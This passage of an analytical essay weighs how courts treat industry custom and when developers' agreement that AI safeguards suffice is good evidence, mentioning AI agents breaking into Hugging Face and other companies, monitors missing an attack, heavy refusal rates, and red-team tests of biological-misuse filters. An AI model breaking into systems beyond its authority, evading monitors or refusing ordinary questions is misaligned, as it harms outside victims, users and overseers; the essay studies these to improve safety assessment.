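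The court disagreed with the doctors about whether a risk of 1 in 25,000 was small enough to accept, though it didn't dispute their figures. It also didn't calculate what testing everyone would cost. If each test cost $10, finding one case would cost $250,000, not counting follow-up tests for healthy patients with high readings. Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless. In his view the ruling came close to strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even if they weren't at fault. Experts can be right about the size of a risk and still lose in court over how much risk is acceptable. AI developers would find it especially hard to show that a risk is acceptable by pointing to one another, since none has published a numerical tolerance.

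### Why falling short counts for more

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats both following custom and departing from it as relevant but not conclusive evidence on whether someone was negligent. Open Casebook quotes the Restatement as saying that compliance with custom "does not preclude a finding of negligence". New Mexico gives jurors much the same instruction, according to NMOneSource. A defendant is still usually entitled to tell the jury about custom. In *Ludman v. Davenport Assumption High School*, a 2017 case published by Justia, a foul ball hit a baseball player in an unprotected part of a dugout. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the judgment against the school partly because the trial judge had excluded its evidence of custom.

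In practice, falling below custom tends to hurt a defendant more than meeting it helps. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a glass shower door shattered and badly cut a tenant in New York, where landlords had been installing safer glass for years. That custom suggested that the precaution was affordable and that his landlord should have known about it. If no landlord had used safer glass, it might have been because the glass didn't work, or just as easily because landlords didn't want to pay for it.

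The difference follows from the incentives described earlier. Suppose an industry is reluctant to spend money on safety, so that only half of all worthwhile precautions become customary, along with 5% of the worthless ones. If worthwhile and worthless precautions are equally common, a customary precaution has a 91% chance of being worthwhile, and any other precaution has a 34% chance. A company that skips a customary precaution has therefore probably been careless, while a company that skips one that isn't customary may or may not have been. In a field that takes too many precautions, the asymmetry would be reversed. Parts of medicine may be like this, if doctors order needless tests for fear of lawsuits.

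In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined a sample of reported decisions on technology. They found that complying with a standard was almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply was rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. For example, after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system, the company wanted to cite an engineering standard that classified its cars as "level 2", meaning that the driver had to supervise at all times. The judge allowed this, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

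The same reasoning would probably apply to AI developers. If one of the companies broken into during Irregular's test runs sued a developer, the developer could show that three of its rivals had also trusted Irregular's environment, which might persuade a jury that the mistake was understandable. But the developer could have tried to reach a public website from inside the test, which would have taken almost no effort. A court that followed Hand could find the developer negligent even though nobody else had checked either.

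Differences between developers' safeguards could matter more in court than their similarities. In FAR.AI's tests, two companies' safeguards withstood every attack while two others' failed. Someone harmed through one of the weaker models could use the stronger ones to show that better protection was feasible, but the comparison wouldn't show that the stronger companies' own protection was sufficient.

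Timing complicates such comparisons. OpenAI did not adopt its rule about pausing after an unexplained serious alert until after the Hugging Face break-in. A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI could have adopted it in June, and OpenAI might reply that nobody knew then that it was needed. Hurwitz and Lu explain that courts distinguish between what was feasible at the time and what the industry then expected, and limit the use of later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI to make these disputes routine because developers change their systems so often.

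### Why medicine has been different

Courts have traditionally let the medical profession set its own standard. A doctor who did what competent colleagues would have done wasn't negligent, even if a jury thought all of them should have done more. One reason is that jurors can't easily judge a surgical technique without relying on other surgeons. Another, which Hurwitz and Lu emphasize, is that doctors belong to a licensed profession that can discipline them, so lawsuits aren't the only check on bad practice. Doctors also get feedback from their patients' outcomes.

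This deference has weakened, though the glaucoma ruling didn't end it. Washington's legislature responded to the ruling in 1975 with a statute that many people expected to restore the old rule. Four years later, the state's Supreme Court decided that doctors could still be liable even if they had followed the profession's usual practice. Most other states didn't follow Washington in declaring an undisputed medical custom negligent. But in 2024 the American Law Institute adopted a "reasonable physician" standard for malpractice in its Restatement. UNLV Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* describes the standard as informed, but not determined, by customary practice. Restatements don't bind courts, so each state can decide whether to adopt it.

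AI developers have a weak claim to the deference that courts once gave doctors. Their work is technical enough to confuse a jury, but AI engineers don't need a licence, and no professional board can stop a careless one from working. Developers also have little experience of how well their safeguards prevent severe harm. A court could take their expertise seriously by hearing expert witnesses, including critics of the industry, without letting the companies decide what counts as reasonable.

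### Whether the people at risk can bargain

One economic argument is that courts should defer to custom when the people at risk deal with the company, but not when they are strangers to it. It is associated with the legal scholar Richard Epstein (1992), in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, and with William Landes and Richard Posner. Customers who bear the risk can pay more for a safer product or go elsewhere, so competition should push companies towards the precautions that customers think are worth the price. A court that demanded more would make customers pay for safety they didn't want. Strangers can't bargain with the company, so industry custom may not reflect their interests, and the court should judge the precautions for itself.

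Suppose a safeguard is said to cost $2 a year per customer and save the average customer $3 in expected losses. If that were true, a company could add it, raise the price by $2.50, and leave both itself and its customers better off. So if customers understand the risk and no company offers the safeguard, it probably costs more or saves less than claimed. Now suppose it would save the customer only 50 cents but save strangers $5. It would still be well worth $2, but no customer would pay that much for it, so companies would probably leave it out. The industry's agreement to omit it would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because companies would omit it whether or not it was worth having.

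On this argument, the tug case was a poor case for overriding custom, because the barge owner had a towing contract with the tug company and could have insisted on working radios. The coal owners, who had contracts with the barge owner, could have pressed it to do so. But if Coxe was right that nearly every tug already had a radio, deferring to custom would have led to the same result.

Some customers of AI companies can bargain well. A bank, for example, can test an AI agent before giving it access to its accounts, demand limits on what the agent may do, and negotiate over who pays for its mistakes. If many banks that do this have accepted the same protection against an agent sending money to the wrong account, a court has some reason to trust their judgment. But someone who signs up for a chatbot accepts standard terms and can't tell a well-guarded model from a poorly guarded one, so he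 can't reward the company that spends more on safety.

People harmed by misuse usually have no bargain with the developer. The victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and Hugging Face didn't agree to let OpenAI's agents test their skills on it. In misuse cases, the attacker is also a customer, who would pay extra for a model without the filter. Honest biologists may want a weaker filter too, since it sometimes refuses their harmless questions and mostly benefits other people. Bargaining can therefore make the customary filter weaker than it would be if companies ignored their customers.

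Business customers can have a reason to demand safeguards that protect strangers too. If the bank's agent broke into another company's systems, the victim might sue the bank. This incentive helps when the customer can be identified and sued, but not when the user is an anonymous criminal.

Customers have little reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe, even though they would suffer in it along with the rest of the public. Suppose a safeguard would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm a year, spread evenly over 8 billion people, and would cost each of a company's 100 million customers $2. The benefit is five times the total cost, but each customer's share of it is only 12.5 cents, so a customer who thought only of herself wouldn't pay for the safeguard.

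A better argument for deferring to custom, even when strangers are at risk, is that courts might set a worse standard. Jurors see only the case in which a precaution would have helped, not the many in which it would have been wasted. Solomon, a legal scholar, questions whether juries are as good at identifying social norms as lawyers tend to assume, and proposes presumptive rules that defer to statutes, custom and the market. These rules would make the law more predictable, and they have some appeal where customs have grown out of long experience. But if a custom reflects only what the industry was willing to pay for, a judge who defers to it avoids some of his own mistakes but adopts the industry's, which seems a bad trade when the risk is severe misuse.

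### What legal scholars expect for AI

Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI standards will carry much weight in court for now. Railways and cars had years of accidents before engineers settled on standards and legislators adopted them. Governments and companies are writing AI standards before much experience has accumulated. Hurwitz and Lu argue that custom is valuable largely because it contains "collective and cumulative learning", and a custom in a new industry can't contain much. The idea is sound, though one of their footnotes attributes the phrase to Hand, whose opinion doesn't include it.

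Standards will probably enter AI cases mainly through expert witnesses. An expert might use a risk-management standard to explain what competent testing looks like, and the other side would argue that the standard was voluntary or didn't fit the case. A company's own framework promising careful testing might make it look responsible, but could hurt it if someone shows that it skipped the tests. Even then, the promise doesn't automatically create a legal duty to the public. Courts usually also ask whether someone relied on the promise or whether it increased the risk, and most victims of misuse will never have read a safety framework.

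In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding frontier developers liable, partly because it is flexible enough to cover systems that do so many different things. He also wants courts to extend negligence so that when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim's case can go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would make industry custom less important. A company hacked by an AI agent wouldn't first have to establish what safeguards developers normally use, and the developer probably couldn't get the case dismissed by showing that its safeguards were typical.

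The two articles differ most on what lawsuits are likely to achieve. Hurwitz and Lu describe a cycle that worked in older industries: accidents reveal weaknesses, lawsuits publicise them, companies adopt better practices, and courts come to expect those practices. Ramakrishnan worries that fear of liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Society depends heavily on the developers to discover those risks, so the cycle could never start. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

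The incidents of 2026 partly support both. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their own failures despite the risk of lawsuits, so liability doesn't prevent all disclosure. But most of those accounts described break-ins that had real victims and would have been hard to hide. For rare catastrophes, Ramakrishnan has the stronger case, because nobody would want to wait for the industry to learn good habits from repeated catastrophes.

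### What AI laws make of industry practice

Three recent texts refer to industry practice or to comparable sources and models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Text | Wording | What depends on it |
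|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "industry-consensus best practices" | Large developers must describe how they approach incorporating these into their frameworks |
| SB 53 | "from a source other than a foundation model" | Whether dangerous information that a model gives out counts towards catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | "industry-consensus best practices" | Large developers must describe how they incorporate these |
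| EU Code | "best practice" and "state of the art" | How good a developer's methods must be, with evaluations held to the higher standard |
| EU Code | "similarly safe or safer" | Whether a developer can skip independent outside evaluation of a model for a given risk |

The two American laws require a developer to explain what it does about best practices, but neither treats following them as proof that a model is safe. Under SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking a promise in its framework, even if every other developer broke the same one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would then have had to make the kind of judgment that Hand made about radios. Lawmakers dropped the ban when they brought the act closer to California's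 law.

SB 53 is stricter than many company frameworks in one respect. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form, but only if the information is available from a textbook or another source that isn't an AI model. A developer therefore can't discount a risk because a rival's badly guarded chatbot provides the same information. This prevents one careless release from lowering the legal baseline for everyone, at least for dangerous information.

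Someone injured by an AI system might cite a breach of these laws in a negligence case. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Courts apply this rule most readily to specific requirements, such as using headlights at night. They would probably hesitate to apply it to a statute that lets each developer write its own rules, although the breach could still count as evidence of negligence.

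The EU Code comes closest to defining good practice by agreement. It describes best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. This is close to industry custom and has the same weakness, since all the providers may accept a bad method. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring evaluations that are at least state of the art, which it defines as going "beyond best practice". If one laboratory develops a much better test, the others can't justify the old one indefinitely by pointing out that most of them still use it. Even the best test available may miss a danger, so the Code separately requires developers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria that they set and justify themselves.

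The "similarly safe or safer" provision saves developers from repeating expensive work on a model that barely differs from one they have already assessed. The Code sensibly limits it to cases where the developer knows enough about the reference model, including its safeguards, and has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. A developer will therefore find it much easier to use its own earlier model as the reference than a competitor's closed one. The main danger is that any mistake in assessing the reference model carries over to every model that a developer excuses by comparison with it.

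Legislators can give industry agreement more force than courts do. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a model that conforms to officially recognised standards is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, and companies help to write such standards. Hurwitz and Lu point out that this presumption concerns regulation and doesn't by itself protect a company from a lawsuit. Some American states have statutes for other products that go further. Under these, a manufacturer that met certain standards is presumed not to be liable, or compliance is practically conclusive in narrow categories. If Congress gave that effect to standards from the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, a court could no longer ask, as Hand did, whether the whole industry had done too little.

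## What kind of agreement would raise confidence

Agreement among developers can be good evidence that a safeguard works, but an observer first has to consider other explanations, such as the developers having copied each other, used the same test or had the same reason to hurry. Philosophers of science have studied when outsiders should trust experts who agree, and their answers suggest what to look for in AI.

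### Knowledge as the best explanation

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Boaz Miller argues that people who can't check a claim themselves, and know only that the experts agree on it, may accept it if the experts' knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. This is an everyday kind of reasoning. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard infers that there is a mouse, because nothing else explains all of this as well.

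An agreement can have other explanations. Experts may be right by accident, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped watch. They may share a bias or have misleading evidence, and so keep making the same mistake with little chance of noticing. Or they may agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, as the geneticists Beatty describes did to protect their panel's authority.

Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of experts' agreement when they share standards of evidence, varied lines of evidence all seem to support their view, and they are socially diverse. Each condition is a matter of degree. Experts who don't meet these conditions may still be right, and may have excellent reasons for their view, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to accept it.

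### Agreeing on the same claim

Experts need shared standards because people can agree on words without agreeing on what they mean. The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo produced a consensus document with terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment". According to research that Miller cites, the meaning of these terms stayed flexible, so the participants could act as if they agreed.

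The social epistemologist Steve Fuller thinks experts must understand a theory the same way, because hidden differences may surface later. Miller thinks this is too strict. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics reveals about reality, but they all use the same mathematics to describe the same observations. An outsider can trust what the physicists agree on and suspend judgment about the rest.

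AI developers don't need to share a philosophy of risk either, but their agreement is evidence only if they are making the same claim, and so far they barely are. They set different thresholds, count different harms as severe, and don't express the risk they would tolerate as a probability. By Miller's reasoning, an outsider should count as agreement only what they all accept, which is roughly that a model able to help make biological weapons needs some protection against misuse.

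It would be better for developers to assess the same claim with different tests. For example, five developers could each use their own testers and attacks to assess whether a skilled attacker who spends 40 hours on a filter has less than a 5% chance of getting around it. A single shared test would make their results easier to compare, but one flaw in it could mislead all five.

### Varied evidence

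If a biologist sees the same pattern through several types of microscope, the pattern is probably in the specimen and not an artefact of one instrument. Miller thinks independent experts are valuable mainly for this reason, since people who work separately tend to use different methods. If they all use the same method, their agreement is worth little more than one expert's opinion.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed judging the experts rather than their methods. He holds that knowledge is the best explanation for agreement when the group is large, nobody was coerced, and no subgroup shares an interest, ideology or other property that would explain its view. He thinks people with different biases are unlikely to agree by accident. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that such accidental agreement has been common in the history of science, and Miller sides with her.

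One of Miller's examples is the stomach ulcer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, and they had several unrelated reasons for rejecting the rival theory that bacteria were to blame. A prominent researcher had published an influential paper that seemed to refute it. Standard physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984, Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and then curing himself. He and his colleague Robin Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

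AI developers could wrongly agree that a safeguard is adequate even if they share no single bias. One company might approve a filter because its testers aren't skilled enough to break it, another because a launch is two weeks away, and a third because a respected vendor recommends it. Their three approvals would be very weak evidence that the filter is adequate.

Developers have access to varied evidence. For a misuse filter, they can combine attacks by experts, automated attacks, trials with novices and records of real use. But Miller also requires that the experts who agree not ignore or suppress evidence against their view, and outsiders can't check this as long as companies decide what to publish.

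Miller asks only that the evidence *seem* to agree, because scientists have no single accepted way to weigh different kinds of study. This standard is reasonable when critics can read most of the studies, but riskier when the companies whose products are being judged hold most of the evidence.

### Who does the agreeing

Even varied evidence can have a hidden common cause. Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking doesn't increase the risk of lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and laboratory studies suggest that smoke becomes less carcinogenic in open air. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded all the research. The evidence is still varied, but the companies' money is now a better explanation of the agreement. Miller would trust the consensus more if it included publicly funded researchers, and non-smokers as well as smokers.

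Social diversity also helps control for influences nobody has thought of. Miller compares it to a randomised drug trial, which is designed to control for unknown causes of illness as well as known ones such as age.

One objection is that science produced many good theories while excluding women and most of the world. Miller replies that some of those theories were less secure than they seemed. He cites the argument that biologists overlooked the egg's active role in fertilisation because they thought of the egg as passive and the sperm as the hero.

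According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can restrain bias without social diversity, and that too much diversity makes this harder. He may be right about fields that have such methods. But AI evaluators say their own science is still far from sufficient, so it matters more who does the assessing.

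Frontier developers differ in nationality, history and business model, but all stand to lose money if they find their own safeguards inadequate. In this respect, approvals from five developers resemble five studies paid for by tobacco companies more than a mix of public and private research. A sixth developer would add little diversity of financial incentives, while a university laboratory or a government institute could add a lot.

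### Ruling out one explanation at a time

Miller's conditions apply to an agreement as a whole. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that when scientists detect the same thing in several ways, each new detection strengthens a hypothesis if it rules out a rival explanation that the earlier detections left open.

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains jiggling in water. To test whether their unusual size and shape caused the motion, he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. To test whether the cause was a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the time Jean Perrin concluded that the motion came from within the liquid, experimenters had ruled out most other explanations.

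Many of these experiments were almost identical, and some peculiarity of water could have affected all of Brown's experiments. Schupbach therefore thinks that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to define the variety that matters. The minerals were a good choice because they probably wouldn't have moved if a vital force had been causing the motion.

The same goes for assessors of AI safeguards. A second assessor that resembles the first in almost every way can still be valuable if it differs on the point people doubt. If observers suspect that the developers' test prompts are too easy, someone in the same building who writes harder prompts is more useful than a foreign laboratory that reuses the developers' prompts.

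Schupbach also shows that ruling out an explanation raises confidence most when that explanation was plausible to begin with. Suppose that after five approvals, an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguard S is adequate. She gives 30% to the possibility that S is inadequate and all five developers used the same weak test, and 20% to everything else. S then passes a stronger test, which it would almost certainly have failed if the weak test explained the approvals. That removes the 30%, and the chance that S is adequate rises to at least 50/(50 + 20), or 71%. If she had given the weak-test explanation only 5% and everything else 45%, the same result might have raised the chance only to 53%.

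The rival explanation and the hypothesis can both be true, since developers may be under pressure to approve S and S may also be adequate. In that case, their approvals are not evidence that S is adequate, because they would have approved it even if it were not.

The earlier example shows how much it can help to rule out a common source. After five unanimous approvals, there was a 46% chance that the common source had caused them, in which case S is only 50% likely to be adequate. There was a 54% chance that it hadn't, in which case S is 99.6% likely to be adequate. The weighted average is 77%. An investigator who established that the common source was absent would raise this to 99.6% without consulting another developer.

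Observers can only test the explanations they think of, which is a good reason to keep Miller's diversity condition as well.

### When a second argument lowers confidence

Engineers who certify critical software sometimes combine two arguments for the same claim, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model of this practice and found that adding the second argument can reduce confidence in the claim.

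Their example is a claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument for it is a long run of tests without a failure, which relies on the oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is correct. The other is a formal verification that the software meets its specification, which relies on the specification being correct. With some plausible numbers, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and together they leave 4.5%.

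With other numbers, the verification undermines the tests:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

An engineer who knew only that the software had passed its tests would have almost no doubt about it. Learning that it had also passed verification should increase her doubt almost ninetyfold, even though verification alone would have reassured her.

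A pass can be evidence of a bad specification. In this example, nearly all software has some fault, so less than 1% of it would pass verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright assume, pessimistically, that all of it would pass against an incorrect one. A pass therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from about 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 27. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, so the testers may have been counting failures as successes.

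Littlewood and Wright searched for numbers that would produce this result, and acknowledge that some of the numbers may not match what real experts believe. They take no position on whether the problem arises in practice. But their example is a good reason to be careful with results that seem too good. AISI found a way around every system in its trends report. If a developer says its own testers attacked a new filter thousands of times and never got through, the filter may be excellent, but the testers may also be weak or their scoring broken.

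### Five features to look for

An observer can learn more from how developers reached an agreement than from how many joined. Five features would help rule out the main rival explanations.

| Feature | Rival explanation it helps to rule out | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers record their judgments before seeing each other's | They followed whoever approved first | Delay, and legal care over what rivals share |
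| They use different test methods | One flawed test misled them all | Duplicated work, and results that are harder to compare |
| Some assessors gain by finding fault | Everyone involved wanted to approve | Fees, false alarms, and outsiders with access to secrets |
| They publish dissent | Someone had doubts but kept quiet | Embarrassment, lawsuits, and hints for attackers |
| They state failure conditions in advance | They changed the standard until the safeguard passed | Less freedom to adapt when threats change |

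Developers could record their judgments separately by each sending a verdict and reasons to a neutral body that publishes them all on the same day. A developer that needs to keep its reasons secret for a while could put them in a document and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from that document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but once the developer releases the document, anyone can use the code to check that it hasn't changed.

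The developers could still discuss their judgments afterwards. Miller's survey cites some studies in which discussion moves groups towards the truth and others in which it makes them more extreme. Solomon and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefer to combine judgments formed separately. If developers record their judgments first and talk later, an observer can use the original judgments and see what changed.

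A neutral body should also reduce the risk under competition law, because the companies wouldn't need to exchange unpublished plans. They would need to be much more careful if they then agreed on release dates or a limit on how strong their safeguards should be.

Developers can use different methods and still share some of the work. They could share a list of dangerous questions, which is expensive to write and risky to copy, while each uses its own attackers. This would save money, but any gap in the list would affect every developer's tests.

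Some assessors gain by finding fault, such as insurers, rivals and researchers who earn a reward for each flaw. Suppose such an assessor reports a flaw in 95% of inadequate filters and, because it is eager to find fault, in 40% of adequate ones. If it reports no flaw, the likelihood ratio in favour of the filter is 0.60/0.05, or 12, four times the ratio of 3 for a developer's approval in the earlier examples. If it reports a flaw, the ratio against the filter is only about 2.4, so the assessor should have to demonstrate the flaw.

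Published dissent is most useful when it includes the reasons for the objection and the company's response. The philosopher Helen Longino includes public criticism and a response to it among her conditions for collective knowledge. Her critics point out that allowing criticism doesn't guarantee that anyone will offer it. If a company reports no dissent year after year, its staff may all agree, or they may be afraid to object. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case shouldn't rest on a single measure and should also take account of negative perspectives and remaining doubts.

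Companies that state failure conditions in advance can't choose a favourable test after seeing the results. Suppose an adequate filter has a 90% chance of passing any given test and an inadequate one has a 20% chance. If the company names one test beforehand, an adequate filter is 4.5 times as likely to pass it as an inadequate one. If the company runs five independent tests and reports only the best result, an adequate filter will almost always pass at least one, but an inadequate filter will too 67% of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.5. A company may have good reason to change its conditions when a new threat appears, but it should publish the change before it runs the next test.

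### How much the features are worth

Separate judgments, different tests and motivated critics all make it less likely that a common source explains an agreement. If better procedures reduced the chance of one from 20%, as in the earlier example, to 2%, the ratio for five unanimous approvals would be

$$\frac{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.9^5}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.3^5} \approx 27.$$

| Chance of a common source | Likelihood ratio for five approvals | Chance that S is adequate, starting from 50% |
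|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.33 | 77% |
| 10% | 6.2 | 86% |
| 5% | 11.7 | 92% |
| 2% | 27 | 96% |

Better procedures can also save money. Two approvals have a ratio of 7.5 if the chance of a common source is 2%, but no number of approvals has a ratio above about 3.5 if that chance is 20%. If a thorough assessment costs $2 million, spending $4 million on two that are nearly independent would be better than spending $10 million on five that may depend on the same flawed test.

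However, developers who work separately can still share a blind spot, so good procedures can't replace a test that detects the flaws they all miss. Suppose, as in the earlier example of hard cases, that a third of inadequate safeguards have a flaw that the field doesn't understand, and that each developer approves 80% of those. Reducing the chance of a common source from 20% to 2% raises the ratio for five approvals from 2.3 to only 4.7. If one of the five also adopts a new method that lets through only 10% of those safeguards, the ratio rises to about 18.

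Nobody has measured the chance of a common source for a real safeguard, so these figures show only how much that chance could matter. A developer that wants outsiders to assume 2% rather than 20% should explain what it did to lower the chance.

### Three attempts at better agreement

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. This suggests that rivals will criticise each other in public if they have access to each other's models, and that a second company's tests can be informative.

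The exercise provided less evidence about safeguards. The companies relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests, so the results describe the models more than the full set of protections users encounter. Each company also knew that both were about to publish reports on the other's models, which may have encouraged them to be polite. Neither was trying to show that a particular safeguard kept risk below a stated tolerance.

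Also in 2025, researchers from several competing developers and other organisations published a joint paper on monitoring models' written reasoning. They described it as a promising but imperfect safeguard and warned that changes in how companies train models could make it stop working. It is encouraging that rivals published these limitations, because they would have left them out of an advertisement. Anthropic's monitors later failed to detect the Mythos 5 attack, which was consistent with the warning.

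But a joint paper, like the geneticists' report, can hide disagreement among its authors. This one supports the claim that this kind of monitoring is worth studying and preserving, which is much weaker than the claim that it is adequate for a particular model.

The most ambitious attempt began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access in October, so by December the arrangement was about two months old. Before the pledges, OpenAI had run a three-week pilot with METR and Redwood, which was much less than a permanent presence.

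Embedded evaluators could reveal doubts that a company would otherwise keep to itself. They might see a failed test that the company never published, or learn that staff had objected to a release. This helps outsiders more if the evaluators can publish unwelcome findings and the company can't end their access for doing so.

If several companies embedded the same evaluator, it would become another common source. The companies could reduce this problem by having a second organisation repeat a sample of the work using different methods.

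### Filters against biological misuse

Filters that block help with biological weapons are a good test case because outsiders have published more about them than about most safeguards. Suppose the claim is that a developer's filters keep a novice from getting decisive help with such a weapon, within a stated tolerance.

The developers probably didn't make their judgments independently. Anthropic published its report on its safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its "High" threshold for biology two months later. OpenAI had its own tests and reasons, but it also had time to read Anthropic's report. An observer can't tell how much the report influenced OpenAI, because neither company recorded a judgment publicly before it could see the other's.

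There is much better evidence of agreement across different test methods. AISI timed expert attackers, while FAR.AI estimated how much an attack would cost. Their results make it hard to argue that the best filters look strong only because one company's tests were easy.

Some assessors also earn money by finding flaws. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered rewards of up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of their biological safeguards. The maximum reward exceeds the $14,000 that FAR.AI's tests covered, although FAR.AI tested later models. But OpenAI required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to report.

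The public learns of disagreement mainly through independent tests, and disagreement inside the companies is harder to see. If each release counts as an approval, outside tests contradicted two of the four approvals in FAR.AI's comparison. That fraction doesn't quite measure how often developers are wrong, because a company may have thought its model needed less protection.

Failure conditions are the weakest feature. The frameworks that SaferAI studied had almost no measurable targets, so outsiders can't tell whether the seven hours that AISI's experts needed, or FAR.AI's $14,000, is enough. One company could treat these figures as a success and another as a reason to delay a release, without either contradicting anything it had published.

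A rough calculation can combine the evidence for the two stronger filters. If there is a 20% chance that two developers' approvals have a common source, both approvals together are about 3.1 times as likely for an adequate filter as for an inadequate one, which raises a 50% chance of adequacy to 76%. Suppose an outside test like FAR.AI's passes 60% of adequate filters and 20% of inadequate ones, for a ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 9.4, which raises the chance to 90%. On these made-up but reasonable figures, one outside test is about as strong evidence as both companies' approvals together.

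That calculation applies only to attackers with modest skill and money, because a pass at $14,000 is weak evidence that the filter would stop a well-funded group. Developers could make the next round of testing much more informative, with almost no extra effort, by announcing beforehand what would count as failure. For example, they could promise to withdraw a model if an outside expert gets around its biological filter in less than 40 hours.
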